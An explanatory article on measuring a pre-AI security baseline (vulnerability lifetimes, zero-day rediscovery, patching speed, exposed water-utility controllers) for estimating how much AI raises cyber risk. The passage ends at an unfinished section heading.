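# Software and hardware security as a baseline for assessing AI-enabled cyber risk

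## What a security baseline is

In AI risk assessment, a security baseline is the state of security against which analysts measure any change that AI causes. It includes the flaws in the world's software and hardware, how quickly owners install fixes, and how many important machines anyone on the internet can reach. Analysts need it because the harm from a cyberattack depends on the target as well as the attacker. An AI system that is useless for attacking a well-defended bank may help an attacker a great deal against a small water utility.

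One such utility serves Aliquippa, in western Pennsylvania. In November 2023 attackers took control of a programmable logic controller (PLC) at its booster station, which regulates water pressure for two nearby townships. A PLC is a small industrial computer that runs equipment directly. Water utilities use PLCs to switch pumps on and off and control the flow of treatment chemicals, according to *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023) by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). An alarm went off, and staff disabled the PLC and ran the station by hand, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA responds to active exploitation of Unitronics PLCs*, which relayed a local television report blaming an Iranian-backed group. CISA knew of no risk to the town's drinking water.

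In August 2026, after a summer of attacks on American water systems, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of controller common in critical infrastructure. Experts interviewed in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) thought AI had reduced the time, money and expertise attackers need, without fundamentally changing how they get in. Previously, an attacker might have had to obtain the controller or study its manuals before attempting an attack. AI therefore made an existing weakness easier to exploit. How much that matters depends on how many such controllers there are, how weak they are, and why attackers had left most of them alone.

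### Flaws and exposure

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that an attacker could use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term for everything from simple coding errors to problems that arise only in rare combinations of program states. It notes that most of the flaws researchers find each year are variants of familiar patterns. An exploit is a working way of using a vulnerability, and a patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. A public catalogue gives each known vulnerability a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, and the US government keeps a shorter list, the KEV, of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

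A system is exposed if it can be reached from the public internet, whether or not it has a known flaw. In July 2026, while attackers were changing the passwords on exposed PLCs to lock operators out, CISA (2026) advised water utilities to disconnect the controllers from the internet, turn on password protection, replace default passwords, and accept remote connections only from known machines. None of these steps involves patching software, and even a controller with perfect code is open to attack if strangers can reach it and the factory password works. Owners do not always know that their controllers are exposed. CISA mentioned cellular modems that operators or contractors had installed and perhaps never documented.

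Controllers of this kind are operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Hardening is any change to a system's code, settings or network that makes it harder to attack. For much OT, hardening starts with the settings and the network, and a count of software flaws omits that part of the baseline.

### The life cycle of a flaw

Flaws in code have a standard timeline. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple version with five dates and four phases between them.

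| Phase | Begins when | Ends when | Who could attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a programmer introduces the flaw | someone finds it | nobody, because nobody knows of it |
| 2 | someone finds it | the public learns of it | the finder, and anyone else who knows |
| 3 | the public learns of it | a patch is available | anyone able to write or obtain an exploit |
| 4 | a patch is available | every affected machine has the patch | the same people, against machines still without the patch |

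Real flaws, such as CVE-2017-18174, have messier histories. This mistake in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, could make the kernel release the same piece of memory twice. It is a memory-safety flaw, meaning one that lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. The flaw entered the code in 2015. Roughly a year later, a developer removed it while tidying up error handling, but nobody labelled the change as a security fix. Six months after that, a change that added new functions brought the flaw back, and developers fixed it again within a month. Many organisations run "stable" versions of software and accept only critical patches, so a fix that nobody has marked as critical often never reaches them. For this reason, Alexopoulos and colleagues count the whole period as time the flaw was in the code, including the six months between the first fix and the flaw's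 return.

Attack becomes possible at the start of Phase 2, and the danger in that phase depends on who found the flaw. An honest finder reports it to a maintainer, the person responsible for accepting changes to an open-source project. The two may agree on an embargo, a period in which they keep the flaw private while someone prepares a fix. The embargo protects users only as long as there is no rediscovery, in which someone else finds the same flaw independently. A dishonest finder tells no one about the flaw and exploits it. A flaw with no publicly available fix is a zero-day, and it stays one through Phase 3.

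Phase 3 looks like the worst of the four because the flaw is public and has no fix. It is also the easiest to eliminate, and many projects do so by publishing the flaw and the fix together. Some vendors, more often those selling proprietary software, patch silently and never disclose the flaw, and in those cases the phases don't follow the table's order.

In phase 4, owners must install the patch on every affected system, a job that CSET describes as easy-sounding but difficult in practice. The usual measure of how long they have is the time to exploit, the interval between a patch's release and the first known attack, which is negative if the attack came first. CSET also describes a common mistake in which a patch blocks one way of exploiting a flaw but leaves the underlying cause in place. Defenders therefore write exploits too, to test patches, although a failed exploit does not prove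 that a patch is sound.

Phases 1 to 3 make up what Alexopoulos and colleagues call a flaw's lifetime, which averaged about four years in the open-source projects they studied. Phase 4 adds to that time.

The timeline also shows why better tools for finding flaws do not automatically improve security. Finding a flaw ends Phase 1, the only phase in which nobody can attack. If discovery speeds up and nothing else does, more flaws will be in the dangerous phases at any one time. Defenders benefit when a patch follows quickly and owners install it, and they benefit most when an attacker would soon have found the same flaw anyway.

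This timeline does not apply to an exposed pump controller with a factory password, because there is nothing to disclose and no patch to wait for. The danger lasts until somebody disconnects the controller or changes the password.

### Absolute risk, uplift and the risk that remains

Discussions of AI and cyberattacks often run together three quantities that a little notation keeps apart. Take one kind of attack, and let $R_0$ be the harm to expect from it in a year if nobody uses AI. Let $R_1$ be the harm if attackers use AI and defenders carry on as before, and $R_2$ the harm if defenders use AI as well. Each of these is an absolute level of risk. The uplift from AI, meaning the extra harm that it adds to what attackers could do without it, is the difference

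$$U = R_1 - R_0.$$

The risk that remains after both sides have adapted is $R_2$.

In much of the literature, "marginal risk" means uplift. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as a difference in risk relative to some baseline and absolute risk as the total amount, and adds that marginal risk is generally easier to measure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) discusses marginal risk alongside two terms from older safety engineering, inherent risk (the level before any protective measures) and residual risk (the level after them). $R_2$ is a residual risk, with defensive AI among the protective measures.

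Uplift is a natural thing to ask about because AI adds to cyberattacks and did not create them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes this point and says the increase should be measured in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Comparing increases in cyberattacks likewise requires knowing the baseline risk, $R_0$. Suppose, for illustration, that AI adds a tenth to a type of fraud costing $1 billion a year and triples a type of sabotage costing $1 million a year. The tripling adds $2 million of harm, while the smaller proportional increase in fraud adds $100 million.

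Estimates of uplift are sometimes mistaken for forecasts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack numerically, comparing a world in which attackers get no meaningful benefit from AI with one in which every attacker in the scenario makes full use of it. They left out new defences, partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Their results are therefore estimates of $U$. $R_2$ could be very different, and could even fall below $R_0$ if AI helps defenders enough.

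One also cannot get $R_2$ by calculating the benefit to defenders separately and subtracting it, because attackers and defenders share tools. Software that detects vulnerabilities may also help attackers find them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the net effect as an open question. This is usually called the offence-defence balance, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains as the relative investment each side needs to win. An early attempt to weigh both sides, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), looked at automated vulnerability detection and judged the marginal risk from openly released models to be low, in part because defenders could use AI too. That judgement applied to the models of early 2024 and becomes outdated as models improve.

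### Why 2022 is the dividing line

Estimating $R_0$ requires data from a time when AI hardly mattered to attackers or defenders. Language models existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, but 2022 is the last year in which people did nearly all attacking, patching and searching for flaws without them.

Other cutoff dates for the baseline are possible. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives a world with only 2023-level technology as an example of a "pre-AI" baseline. Murray and colleagues used statistics from roughly the two or three years before their 2025 report, reasoning that attackers had not yet widely adopted AI. They note that as late as May 2024, GPT-4o could solve only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. This is a fair argument for attacks that demand technical skill, but a weaker one for phishing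 emails, which a model can help write even if it is bad at hacking exercises. An earlier cutoff avoids this problem but relies on older data, and the same researchers acknowledge that figures more than a year old may no longer describe the present.

Measurements taken after the line mix the old state of security with the effects of AI. The clearest case is counts of newly discovered flaws, which depend heavily on how hard people look. Alexopoulos and colleagues distrust them as a measure of software quality for this reason. If people use AI to search much harder, the count rises even though the code is no worse. Attack counts have a similar problem. CISA knew of more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers targeted in July 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA: Over 100 Internet-Exposed Water Systems Targeted in July Cyberattacks*). Exposure explains part of that number and AI perhaps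 explains part too, but the count alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Patching speeds from 2026 include the opposite effect, because some defenders were also using AI.

Fixing the baseline also keeps it from creeping upward. AI companies variously compare their new models with human performance, the world at some earlier date, their own previous model or a competitor's model. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, Williams and colleagues found at least six that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) raises the objection that comparing AI only with earlier AI can gradually make intolerable risks look normal. If each new model adds 5% to the risk left by its predecessor, ten models in a row add 63%. A comparison with 2022 would show the full increase,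 but comparisons between successive models would each show only 5%.

### Two readings of a weak baseline

People can agree that the baseline is poor, with many unpatched flaws and exposed machines, and still draw opposite conclusions about AI, because they disagree about what held attackers back before AI.

On one reading, AI adds little because attackers already had easy targets. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, writing as MalwareTech (2026), points out in *Machine Speed is a lie* that attacks were automated long before language models. Robert Morris, a student at Cornell, released a piece of malicious software in 1988, and in 2017 the WannaCry worm, which Hutchins stopped, spread on its own to millions of systems. Hutchins maintains that the defences that prevent even the fastest attacks are not new and require no AI. *taking the myth out of claude mythos*, from ISACA, a professional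 association for IT security and auditing, similarly argues that most breaches need nothing advanced, because stolen passwords, wrongly configured systems and deceived employees are still enough.

On the other reading, attackers' time was the limit, and low-effort automated attacks are dangerous because easy targets remain. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, uses the 2016 breach of the ride-hailing company Uber as an example. Two criminals had acquired more than 100,000 working logins to the private code repositories of many organisations. They ranked the organisations by popularity, attacked Uber, and had time to use one other set of logins before their arrest. Sanabria calculates that 99.997% of the logins went unused. If that is typical, most weak systems have escaped attack because attackers lacked the time to reach them. AI that does the attackers' work would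 remove that protection, so it would give them the most uplift where the baseline is weakest.

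## Flaws in software before language models

Nobody knows how many flaws the world's software contained in 2022, because a flaw is recorded only when somebody finds it. A rough guess can start from how often programmers make mistakes. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the US research institute RAND, cites estimates that programmers leave 3 to 20 bugs in every 1,000 lines of code, which thorough review can cut by a factor of 10 to 100. A reviewed program of a million lines would then contain between 30 and 2,000 bugs. Only some bugs are vulnerabilities, and attackers can exploit only some vulnerabilities. *Estimating Software Vulnerability Counts in the Context of Cyber Risk Assessments* (Llansó and McNeil) combines several sources of data to estimate the proportion of a system's flaws that remain undiscovered, but nobody can check such an estimate against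 a true count.

Researchers have mostly measured things that leave a record, such as how old flaws were when they were fixed, how often two parties find the same flaw, and whether discoveries slow down as people remove flaws.

### How long flaws stay in the code

Alexopoulos and colleagues collected CVEs from 11 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, the browsers Firefox and Chromium, and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts traffic for millions of websites. All 11 consist mainly of C or C++ code, and each had at least 100 CVEs. The dataset contains 5,914 of the projects' 11,959 CVEs, because the researchers could match only about half to the change that fixed the flaw.

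Dating a fix is easy once somebody has identified it. Dating the original mistake is much harder. Programmers keep their code in version-control systems, which record when somebody last changed each line, so one can take the lines that a fix touched and look up their dates. Usually there are several. An earlier study by Li and Paxson took the most recent date, which gives a lower bound on the flaw's age. Alexopoulos and colleagues took a weighted average instead:

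$$\hat{d} = \frac{\sum_i b_i d_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the date of an earlier change and $b_i$ is the number of times the fix traces back to it. If three lines of a fix trace back to 2012 and one line to 2016, the estimate is 2013, whereas Li and Paxson's method would give 2016.

To test the method, they used 1,171 CVEs for which maintainers or other researchers had already identified the change that caused the flaw. Li and Paxson's method underestimated the average lifetime by 347 days, and the weighted average overestimated it by 117 days. Errors for single flaws have a standard deviation of more than 900 days, so the researchers report only averages over at least 20 flaws, with an estimated margin of error of about 395 days. With 100 flaws, the margin falls to 176 days. They obtained lifetimes for 5,436 CVEs in total.

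| Project | CVEs matched to a fix | Mean lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 1,580 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Firefox | 1,498 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | 1,473 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| OpenSSL | 144 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| PHP | 281 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Tcpdump | 115 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| All 11 projects, pooled | 5,914 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Chromium, Firefox and Linux account for more than three quarters of the flaws, so they largely determine the pooled mean of about four years. If each project counts equally, the mean is 5.3 years, which is probably the better figure for a typical project.

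Lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. With a mean of four years, the share of flaws still in the code after $t$ years is

$$S(t) = e^{-t/4}.$$

Half the flaws remain after about 2.8 years, 37% after four years, and 14% after eight. The curve fits very well up to about 11.5 years, which covers 94% of the data. It then gradually diverges, partly because no flaw can be older than the code that contains it.

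Under an exponential model, a flaw that has already survived eight years is as likely to last another four as one introduced yesterday. The study also found that a flaw's type makes no significant difference to its lifetime within the projects tested, which is consistent with this model. Lifetimes do differ by type across all the projects combined, but only because some types are more common in projects where flaws of all types last longer. Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that people seem to find a project's flaws in random order.

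These figures cover only flaws that somebody eventually found and catalogued. They exclude any mistake from 2005 that nobody has noticed, so the true share of flaws still in place after eight years is probably higher than 14%.

Automated testing had no visible effect on these lifetimes. Its best-known form is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any make it fail. Open-source projects began using modern fuzzers widely around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the average lifetime to jump as fuzzers turned up very old flaws, and then to drop as they caught new flaws early. They compared memory-related flaws in Linux, the natural targets of fuzzing, with all other Linux flaws from 2011 to 2020. Lifetimes in the two groups followed much the same trend, with neither the jump nor the drop.

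One explanation is that nobody ever finishes fuzzing a large program. A researcher fuzzing Linux's USB code reported a batch of flaws in 2017 and another in 2019, and a separate team used a new technique to find more in versions that others had already fuzzed extensively. Fuzzing may also have made Linux considerably safer without changing the lifetimes in the catalogue. One fuzzer led to fixes for more than 3,000 Linux bugs, but most never received a CVE, in some cases because developers fixed them before the next release.

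### How long a secret flaw stays secret

The time a flaw has spent in the code does not show how long someone who finds it can keep it secret. Ablon and Bogart obtained unusual data on this, covering 207 exploits for zero-days from 2002 to 2016. The data came from a private group of exploit developers, which they call BUSBY and treat as a stand-in for a sophisticated state. For each exploit, they checked whether anyone else had since made the flaw public. They measured from when BUSBY found the flaw, so their figures exclude the time it had already spent in the code.

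The exploits had an average life of 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted no more than 1.51 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. The average is partly an extrapolation, because many of the flaws were still secret when the data ended. Ablon and Bogart fitted an exponential curve to the 127 exploits with a known starting date and a clear status. In this curve, flaws become public at a constant rate of 0.145 a year, so the average life is $1/0.145$ years.

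BUSBY's records suggest that exploits stop working more often because of independent discovery than because of ordinary changes to the code. Outsiders had published the flaws behind 75 of the 207 exploits, while changes to the code had removed the flaws behind 21. Developers, however, said that ordinary code changes are the cause in most cases and that independent discovery is less common.

In the study, BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding a flaw. Ablon and Bogart estimated the labour cost of finding a flaw and building the exploit at about $30,000, excluding equipment and failed attempts.

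The report's most quoted figure is that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-days within a year. This is hard to square with an average life of 6.9 years. At a constant rate of 0.145 a year, the share that becomes public within a year should be

$$1 - e^{-0.145} \approx 13.5\%.$$

In the data it was higher still for new exploits, since 26 of the 127 died in their first year.

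The gap comes from the way Ablon and Bogart calculated the 5.7%. Ablon describes the procedure in slides also titled *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. At the end of each year, one calculates the share of the stockpile that has become public, removes those exploits, and adds new ones during the next year. The 5.7% is the median of the yearly shares.

This procedure lowers the result in several ways. The stockpile for this calculation contained 192 exploits, including some for abandoned software that would never receive a patch, some that relied on flaws a rewrite had already removed, and some whose status was uncertain. In a typical year, secret exploits for maintained software made up only about 48% of the total. Counting deaths against that group alone would raise the rate to roughly 11%. New exploits also lower the rate, because one that BUSBY found in November had only a month to become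 public before the count. The median gives no extra weight to years in which many exploits died. It is 0.87% over 90-day periods and zero over 30-day periods, even though outsiders published about 40% of the flaws over the full 14 years.

The 5.7% figure describes a mixed stockpile in a typical year. The first-year death rate of about a fifth is a better guide for a newly found flaw in maintained software, although it is based on only 127 exploits.

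Another limit, noted by Clary (2017) in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, is that Ablon and Bogart could observe only flaws that became public. Governments that hoard zero-days worry most that a rival will find the same flaw and also keep it secret. The flaws that rival states find could overlap less than the public data suggest if their agencies attack different systems, or more if they search in similar ways.

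### How often two people find the same flaw

Most earlier estimates of rediscovery were low. Ablon and Bogart cite a study of programmes that pay people to report flaws, which found that others had also discovered roughly 2% to 5% of them. A 2015 model put the overlap at 9% for software not tested for security and 0.08% for more secure software.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found higher rates in *Taking Stock*. They measured the share of flaws in widely used products that more than one party had discovered. It was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser between 2009 and 2017, and 21.9% for its Android operating system between 2016 and 2017.

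These figures are sensitive to method. They come from the October revision of *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017), which acknowledged two mistakes in the version published that July. Slides by Herr, Ablon and colleagues from before the revision give only 6.2% for Chrome and 10.1% overall.

The rates from *Taking Stock* and the RAND report are compatible because they measure different things. *Taking Stock* counted duplicates among flaws in products that many people examine. The RAND report measured how often the public found flaws that one private group already knew about, and that group may have been looking for different flaws with different techniques. People who search the same code in the same way would probably find the same flaws more often. Discoveries also cluster in time. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original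 flaw's disclosure. A new tool, or new attention to one part of a program, can lead several people to the same flaw at about the same time.

A reasonable range for the rediscovery rate before language models is therefore about 5% to 20%, depending on the product and who is searching. The duplicate AI reports that maintainers received in 2026 fall outside that earlier experience.

### Does the supply of flaws run out?

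Fixing 40 exploitable flaws in a program makes an attacker's job much harder if the program has 50, but hardly any harder if it has 5,000. Security experts disagreed for years about which case is closer to the truth. Ablon and Bogart contrast Bruce Schneier, who argued in 2014 that vulnerabilities are plentiful, with Dan Geer, who argued that year that they are scarce enough for the US government to corner the market in them.

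In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Rescorla tested the assumption behind all this work, that finding and patching flaws leaves fewer for attackers. If so, the rate at which people discover flaws in a given piece of software should fall over time. Rescorla could not rule out that the rate stayed constant over long periods, and found no evidence that the software's quality improved substantially.

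Later work did not settle the matter. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite Rescorla's study and a 2020 study that some of them co-wrote as evidence that discovery rates may not be falling. They add that any fall could just mean that people were searching less, since discovery rates, like raw counts of flaws, depend on how hard people look.

Some evidence for depletion comes from OpenBSD, a free operating system. Two statistical models that fit the discovery of flaws in one early version imply that the supply was shrinking, although models without depletion might fit the same data. Ozment and Schechter (2006), whom Ablon and Bogart cite, put the density of reported flaws in OpenBSD at between 0 and 0.033 per 1,000 lines, or at most 33 per million. This range excludes unreported flaws, so it doesn't show that the total supply is small enough to exhaust.

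Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of a flaw when it was fixed rose by about 43 days a year. They think this probably happened because the code as a whole grew older while developers added flaws at least as fast as they removed them. Another explanation, which a Linux developer suggested in 2010, is that developers were introducing fewer new flaws and working through a backlog of old ones. In that case, young flaws should have become a smaller share of those fixed, changing the shape of the age distribution. The distribution stayed exponential and only stretched toward older ages.

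Encouragingly, Alexopoulos and colleagues found that flaws were younger on average than the code around them, and that in some projects, including Chromium, the gap widened over time. This suggests that the oldest parts of a program can mature until people rarely find flaws there, even while new code keeps the total up. The researchers doubt that people pay so much less attention to very old code that this explains the result.

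Rediscovery rates would indicate how many flaws a program contains if people searched at random. If a program contained 1,000 flaws and bug hunters found and published 100 of them in a year, someone with a secret stock of flaws in that program would expect to lose about 10% of it. If the program contained 10,000 flaws, the expected loss would be 1%. On that assumption, rates of 5% to 20% suggest that the supply is small enough for people to deplete it noticeably. But people don't search at random. Those with similar tools can often find the same flaws even when flaws are plentiful, and those with different tools may rarely do so even when flaws are scarce. Ablon and Bogart therefore say that the low rediscovery rate they found could mean that flaws are dense or that they are very hard to find.

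The evidence from before 2022 gives little sign that people were depleting the flaws in any large program that was still growing, but some sign that they were reducing the number in its older parts. There is more hope for software that is no longer being developed, since each fix reduces the total number of flaws. All of this evidence reflects the speed at which people could search. A far greater effort might exhaust a supply of flaws that human researchers barely reduced, but these studies don't show how much effort that would take.

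### Memory safety and Heartbleed

A large share of serious flaws were memory-safety flaws. C and C++ leave much of memory management to the programmer, whose mistakes cause these flaws. Of the 127 BUSBY exploits with known lifetimes, 64 relied on memory corruption and another 20 on other mistakes in handling memory, together 66%. Skilled developers thought these flaws worth turning into exploits, so the figure is a better guide to serious flaws than a count of all CVEs would be. The sample also includes some web software written in other languages, and the best-known figures for large C and C++ products are slightly higher. Microsoft reported that memory-safety flaws made up about 70% of the flaws it patched each year, and the Chromium project reported about the same share of its high-severity security bugs. Because of such figures, several large projects chose to write new code in languages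 that prevent most of these mistakes.

Memory-safety flaws were common, but they were not unusually hard to find. In Chromium they lasted 770 days on average, compared with 758 days for all flaws.

The most famous of them is probably Heartbleed, a mistake in OpenSSL that let attackers read a server's memory, including the private keys that protect its encrypted traffic. Millions of websites relied on the library, but only a handful of people maintained it, one of them full-time. The flaw became public in April 2014, after about two years in released versions, compared with an average of seven years for OpenSSL flaws. Ablon and Bogart knew of no confirmed attacks that used it, though many people suspect somebody exploited it while it was still a zero-day. After allegations that the US National Security Agency had known about Heartbleed, the government revealed for the first time its process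 for deciding which flaws to disclose, according to Clary.

OpenSSL also had the lowest rediscovery rate of the four products in the slides by Herr, Ablon and colleagues. Only two of its 85 flaws from 2014 to 2016 were found by more than one party. The rate is very uncertain with so few cases, and it may be low only because the project had few maintainers and hardly anybody was looking for flaws.

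## How quickly fixes are installed

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. The WannaCry worm began spreading through that flaw on 12 May, 59 days later. It locked the files on each machine it reached and demanded payment, and hospitals across England had to cancel appointments. The worm could not use the flaw to enter a machine that had the March patch. Some victims still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014, and Microsoft released no free patch for it until after the attack began. But most infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched in March.

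### From release to installation

Before installing a patch, an organisation has to find out which of its machines need it. Many keep a central inventory, but the records become outdated, and *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) advises correcting them with automated scans. The search is harder when the flaw is in a component of other companies' products, as with Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a popular logging library. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security firm Black Duck recalls in CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) that security teams could not patch a library buried in thousands of dependencies. Organisations often cannot replace such a component themselves and have to wait for each supplier to release an update.

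Staff then test the patch, because it may break working software. Many servers and network devices also have to restart, so staff wait for a maintenance window, a scheduled period when an interruption is acceptable. If a supplier no longer supports a product, there may be no patch, and the owner has to replace the product or isolate it from the network.

These steps take much longer for some machines than for others. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) examines 52 flaws from the KEV, the US list of flaws used in attacks. Qualys sells software for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and its data come from scans of its customers' machines. For flaws on laptops and desktops, where automated patching is common, the median time to fix was consistently under 14 days. The median was 125 days for a flaw in WebLogic, which runs business applications, and 232 days for one in Cisco's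 network equipment. A minority of neglected machines raises the mean above the median. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a framework for building web applications, the median was 49 days and the mean was 266.

### How much stays open

An average repair time leaves out whatever nobody has repaired. A survival curve avoids this by following every case from a fixed starting point, whether or not it is ever resolved. For patching, the curve is

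$$S(t) = \frac{\text{instances still open } t \text{ days after the start}}{\text{all instances}},$$

where an instance is one flaw on one machine. Suppose ten machines have a flaw, and their owner patches five in the first week, two more by day 28, and the other three never. Then $S(7)$ is 50% and $S(28)$ is 30%. The average repair time of the seven patched machines could be under two weeks, which would give no hint of the other three.

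Qualys supplied curves of this kind for the 2026 edition of the Data Breach Investigations Report, an annual study by the telecoms company Verizon. They cover 1.01 billion records of KEV flaws and measure time from the day CISA adds a flaw to the list. Each year runs from November to October.

| Year to October | Instances (millions) | Open after 7 days | After 28 days | After 91 days | After 364 days | Backlog at day 28 (millions) |
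|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68.7 | 61.5% | 44.6% | 32.4% | 18.0% | 30.6 |
| 2023 | 120.8 | 70.7% | 34.8% | 19.4% | 7.3% | 42.0 |
| 2024 | 295.8 | 60.0% | 27.0% | 14.6% | 5.1% | 79.8 |
| 2025 | 527.3 | 68.1% | 35.0% | 20.6% | 9.0% | 184.3 |

WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch for the flaw it exploited was released. In 2025, a worm arriving 59 days after the start of the clock would have found between a fifth and a third of instances still unpatched. This comparison favors owners, because a KEV listing publicly warns them that attacks have already happened.

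The backlog at day 28 is the number of instances multiplied by the share still open. Between 2022 and 2025 the number grew 7.7-fold while the share fell to 0.78 of its earlier level, so the backlog grew by a factor of

$$7.7 \times 0.78 \approx 6.0.$$

The backlog therefore grew entirely because there were more instances, and faster fixing offset some of that growth. If 44.6% of instances had still been open after 28 days in 2025, the backlog would have been 235 million.

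The 2022 figures are a weak baseline, however, because CISA launched the KEV in November 2021 and Qualys warns that organisations were still new to it. Comparing 2023 with 2025 is more reliable and leads to the same conclusion. The share still open at day 28 was nearly the same in both years, while the number of instances and the backlog each grew 4.4-fold.

Both measures worsened between 2024 and 2025. If the share had stayed at its 2024 level of 27%, the 2025 backlog would have been 142 million. The rise in the share to 35% added another 42 million, for a total of 184 million.

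The growth in volume is harder to interpret. A single Windows flaw on a million laptops counts as a million instances, and the total also rises when Qualys scans more machines. Qualys attributes the growth partly to "broader organizational coverage" in the main text of its report, but says in an appendix that the number of organisations grew only modestly and that each had more open flaws. Verizon found that the median number of KEV flaws an organisation had to patch rose 45% in the last year, from 11 to 16, while Qualys's instances rose 78%. The percentages are therefore a better guide to patching worldwide than the counts in millions.

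Even the percentages depend partly on how soon CISA lists a flaw. Qualys counts machines that owners patched before the KEV listing as closed on day 0, and its figures imply that the share still open at the end of that day rose from 80% in 2024 to 86% in 2025. Much of the year's deterioration was therefore already present by the end of day 0. One possible reason is that CISA now lists flaws sooner. The *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* from Rapid7, another security vendor, shows the median time to a KEV listing falling from 8.5 days to 5. Earlier listing gives owners less time to patch beforehand, so the share still open can rise even if owners patch as quickly as before. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because among machines still open at the end of day 0, the share still open on day 28 also rose, from 34% to 41%.

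### Is there a limit to patching speed?

Measuring from when a scan first detects the flaw removes the effect of CISA's timing. On this measure, between 58% and 64% of instances were still unfixed after a week in each of the four years. IT Brew's *By the numbers* quotes Alex Pinto, lead author of Verizon's report, as saying, "'Patch faster' is not an argument anymore. It's impossible."

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), by Qualys's head of threat research, also argues that no gradual investment in staff, tools or process will close the gap, and that organisations need automated fixing. Qualys sells automated fixing, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The data support a narrower claim, because the share of instances still open at day 28 fell from 34.8% in 2023 to 27.0% in 2024, even though the number of instances more than doubled. Rising volume does not always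 overwhelm defenders, and one bad year is little evidence that they have reached a permanent limit.

The first-week figure has probably stayed steady because organisations choose to test patches and install them in monthly maintenance windows. The short repair times for laptops and desktops suggest that automation helps where a failed patch is easy to undo. They are weaker evidence about a server that a hospital cannot restart during the day. Pinto advised limiting what attackers can reach, for instance by dividing networks into segments, which does not require faster patching.

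### Why one median is 9 days and another is 43

Verizon found that, among more than 13,000 organisations, only 26% of KEV flaws were fully fixed in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. Qualys reports a much shorter median of 9 days from detection to closure in both years.

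Qualys measures how long it takes to fix a flaw on one machine, and its median leaves out machines that remain unpatched. Verizon instead measures how long an organisation takes to patch a flaw on all its machines, so the slowest machine determines the result. Suppose an organisation has the same flaw on 100 machines, and it patches half of them within 9 days, most of the rest over the next month, and the last on day 43. Qualys's method would give a median of about 9 days, while Verizon's would give 43. If the organisation never patched the last machine, the flaw would never count as fully fixed under Verizon's method.

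The figure of 26% fully fixed is also less alarming than it sounds, because CPO Magazine reports that organisations had partly fixed another 58% of the flaws and left only 16% unfixed. A partly fixed flaw could be patched on 99 machines in 100 or on only one, and the difference matters a great deal to an attacker who needs only one way in.

Verizon's median of 43 days presumably covers only the flaws that organisations fixed completely, since they fixed only 26% and a median for all flaws would require at least half to be fixed. Qualys's median of 9 days also leaves out unfixed flaws. Its customers had 47 million instances still open at the end of the 2025 data, up from 11 million a year earlier, and these can't lengthen the median until they are closed. A steady median is therefore weak evidence that patching has not slowed.

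Verizon also found that 31% of breaches with a known starting point began with the exploitation of a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. Exploitation overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the breaches date from November 2024 to October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted searching for flaws. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws to patch, which may well be right, but patching speed cannot explain breaches through zero-days, for which no patch existed.

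The ranking also depends on which company's cases are counted. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found exploits behind 32% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025, about the same share as Verizon found. But exploits had already been the most common way into Mandiant's clients' systems for five years, according to *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the company's annual report (Kutscher, 2026).

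### When attacks begin

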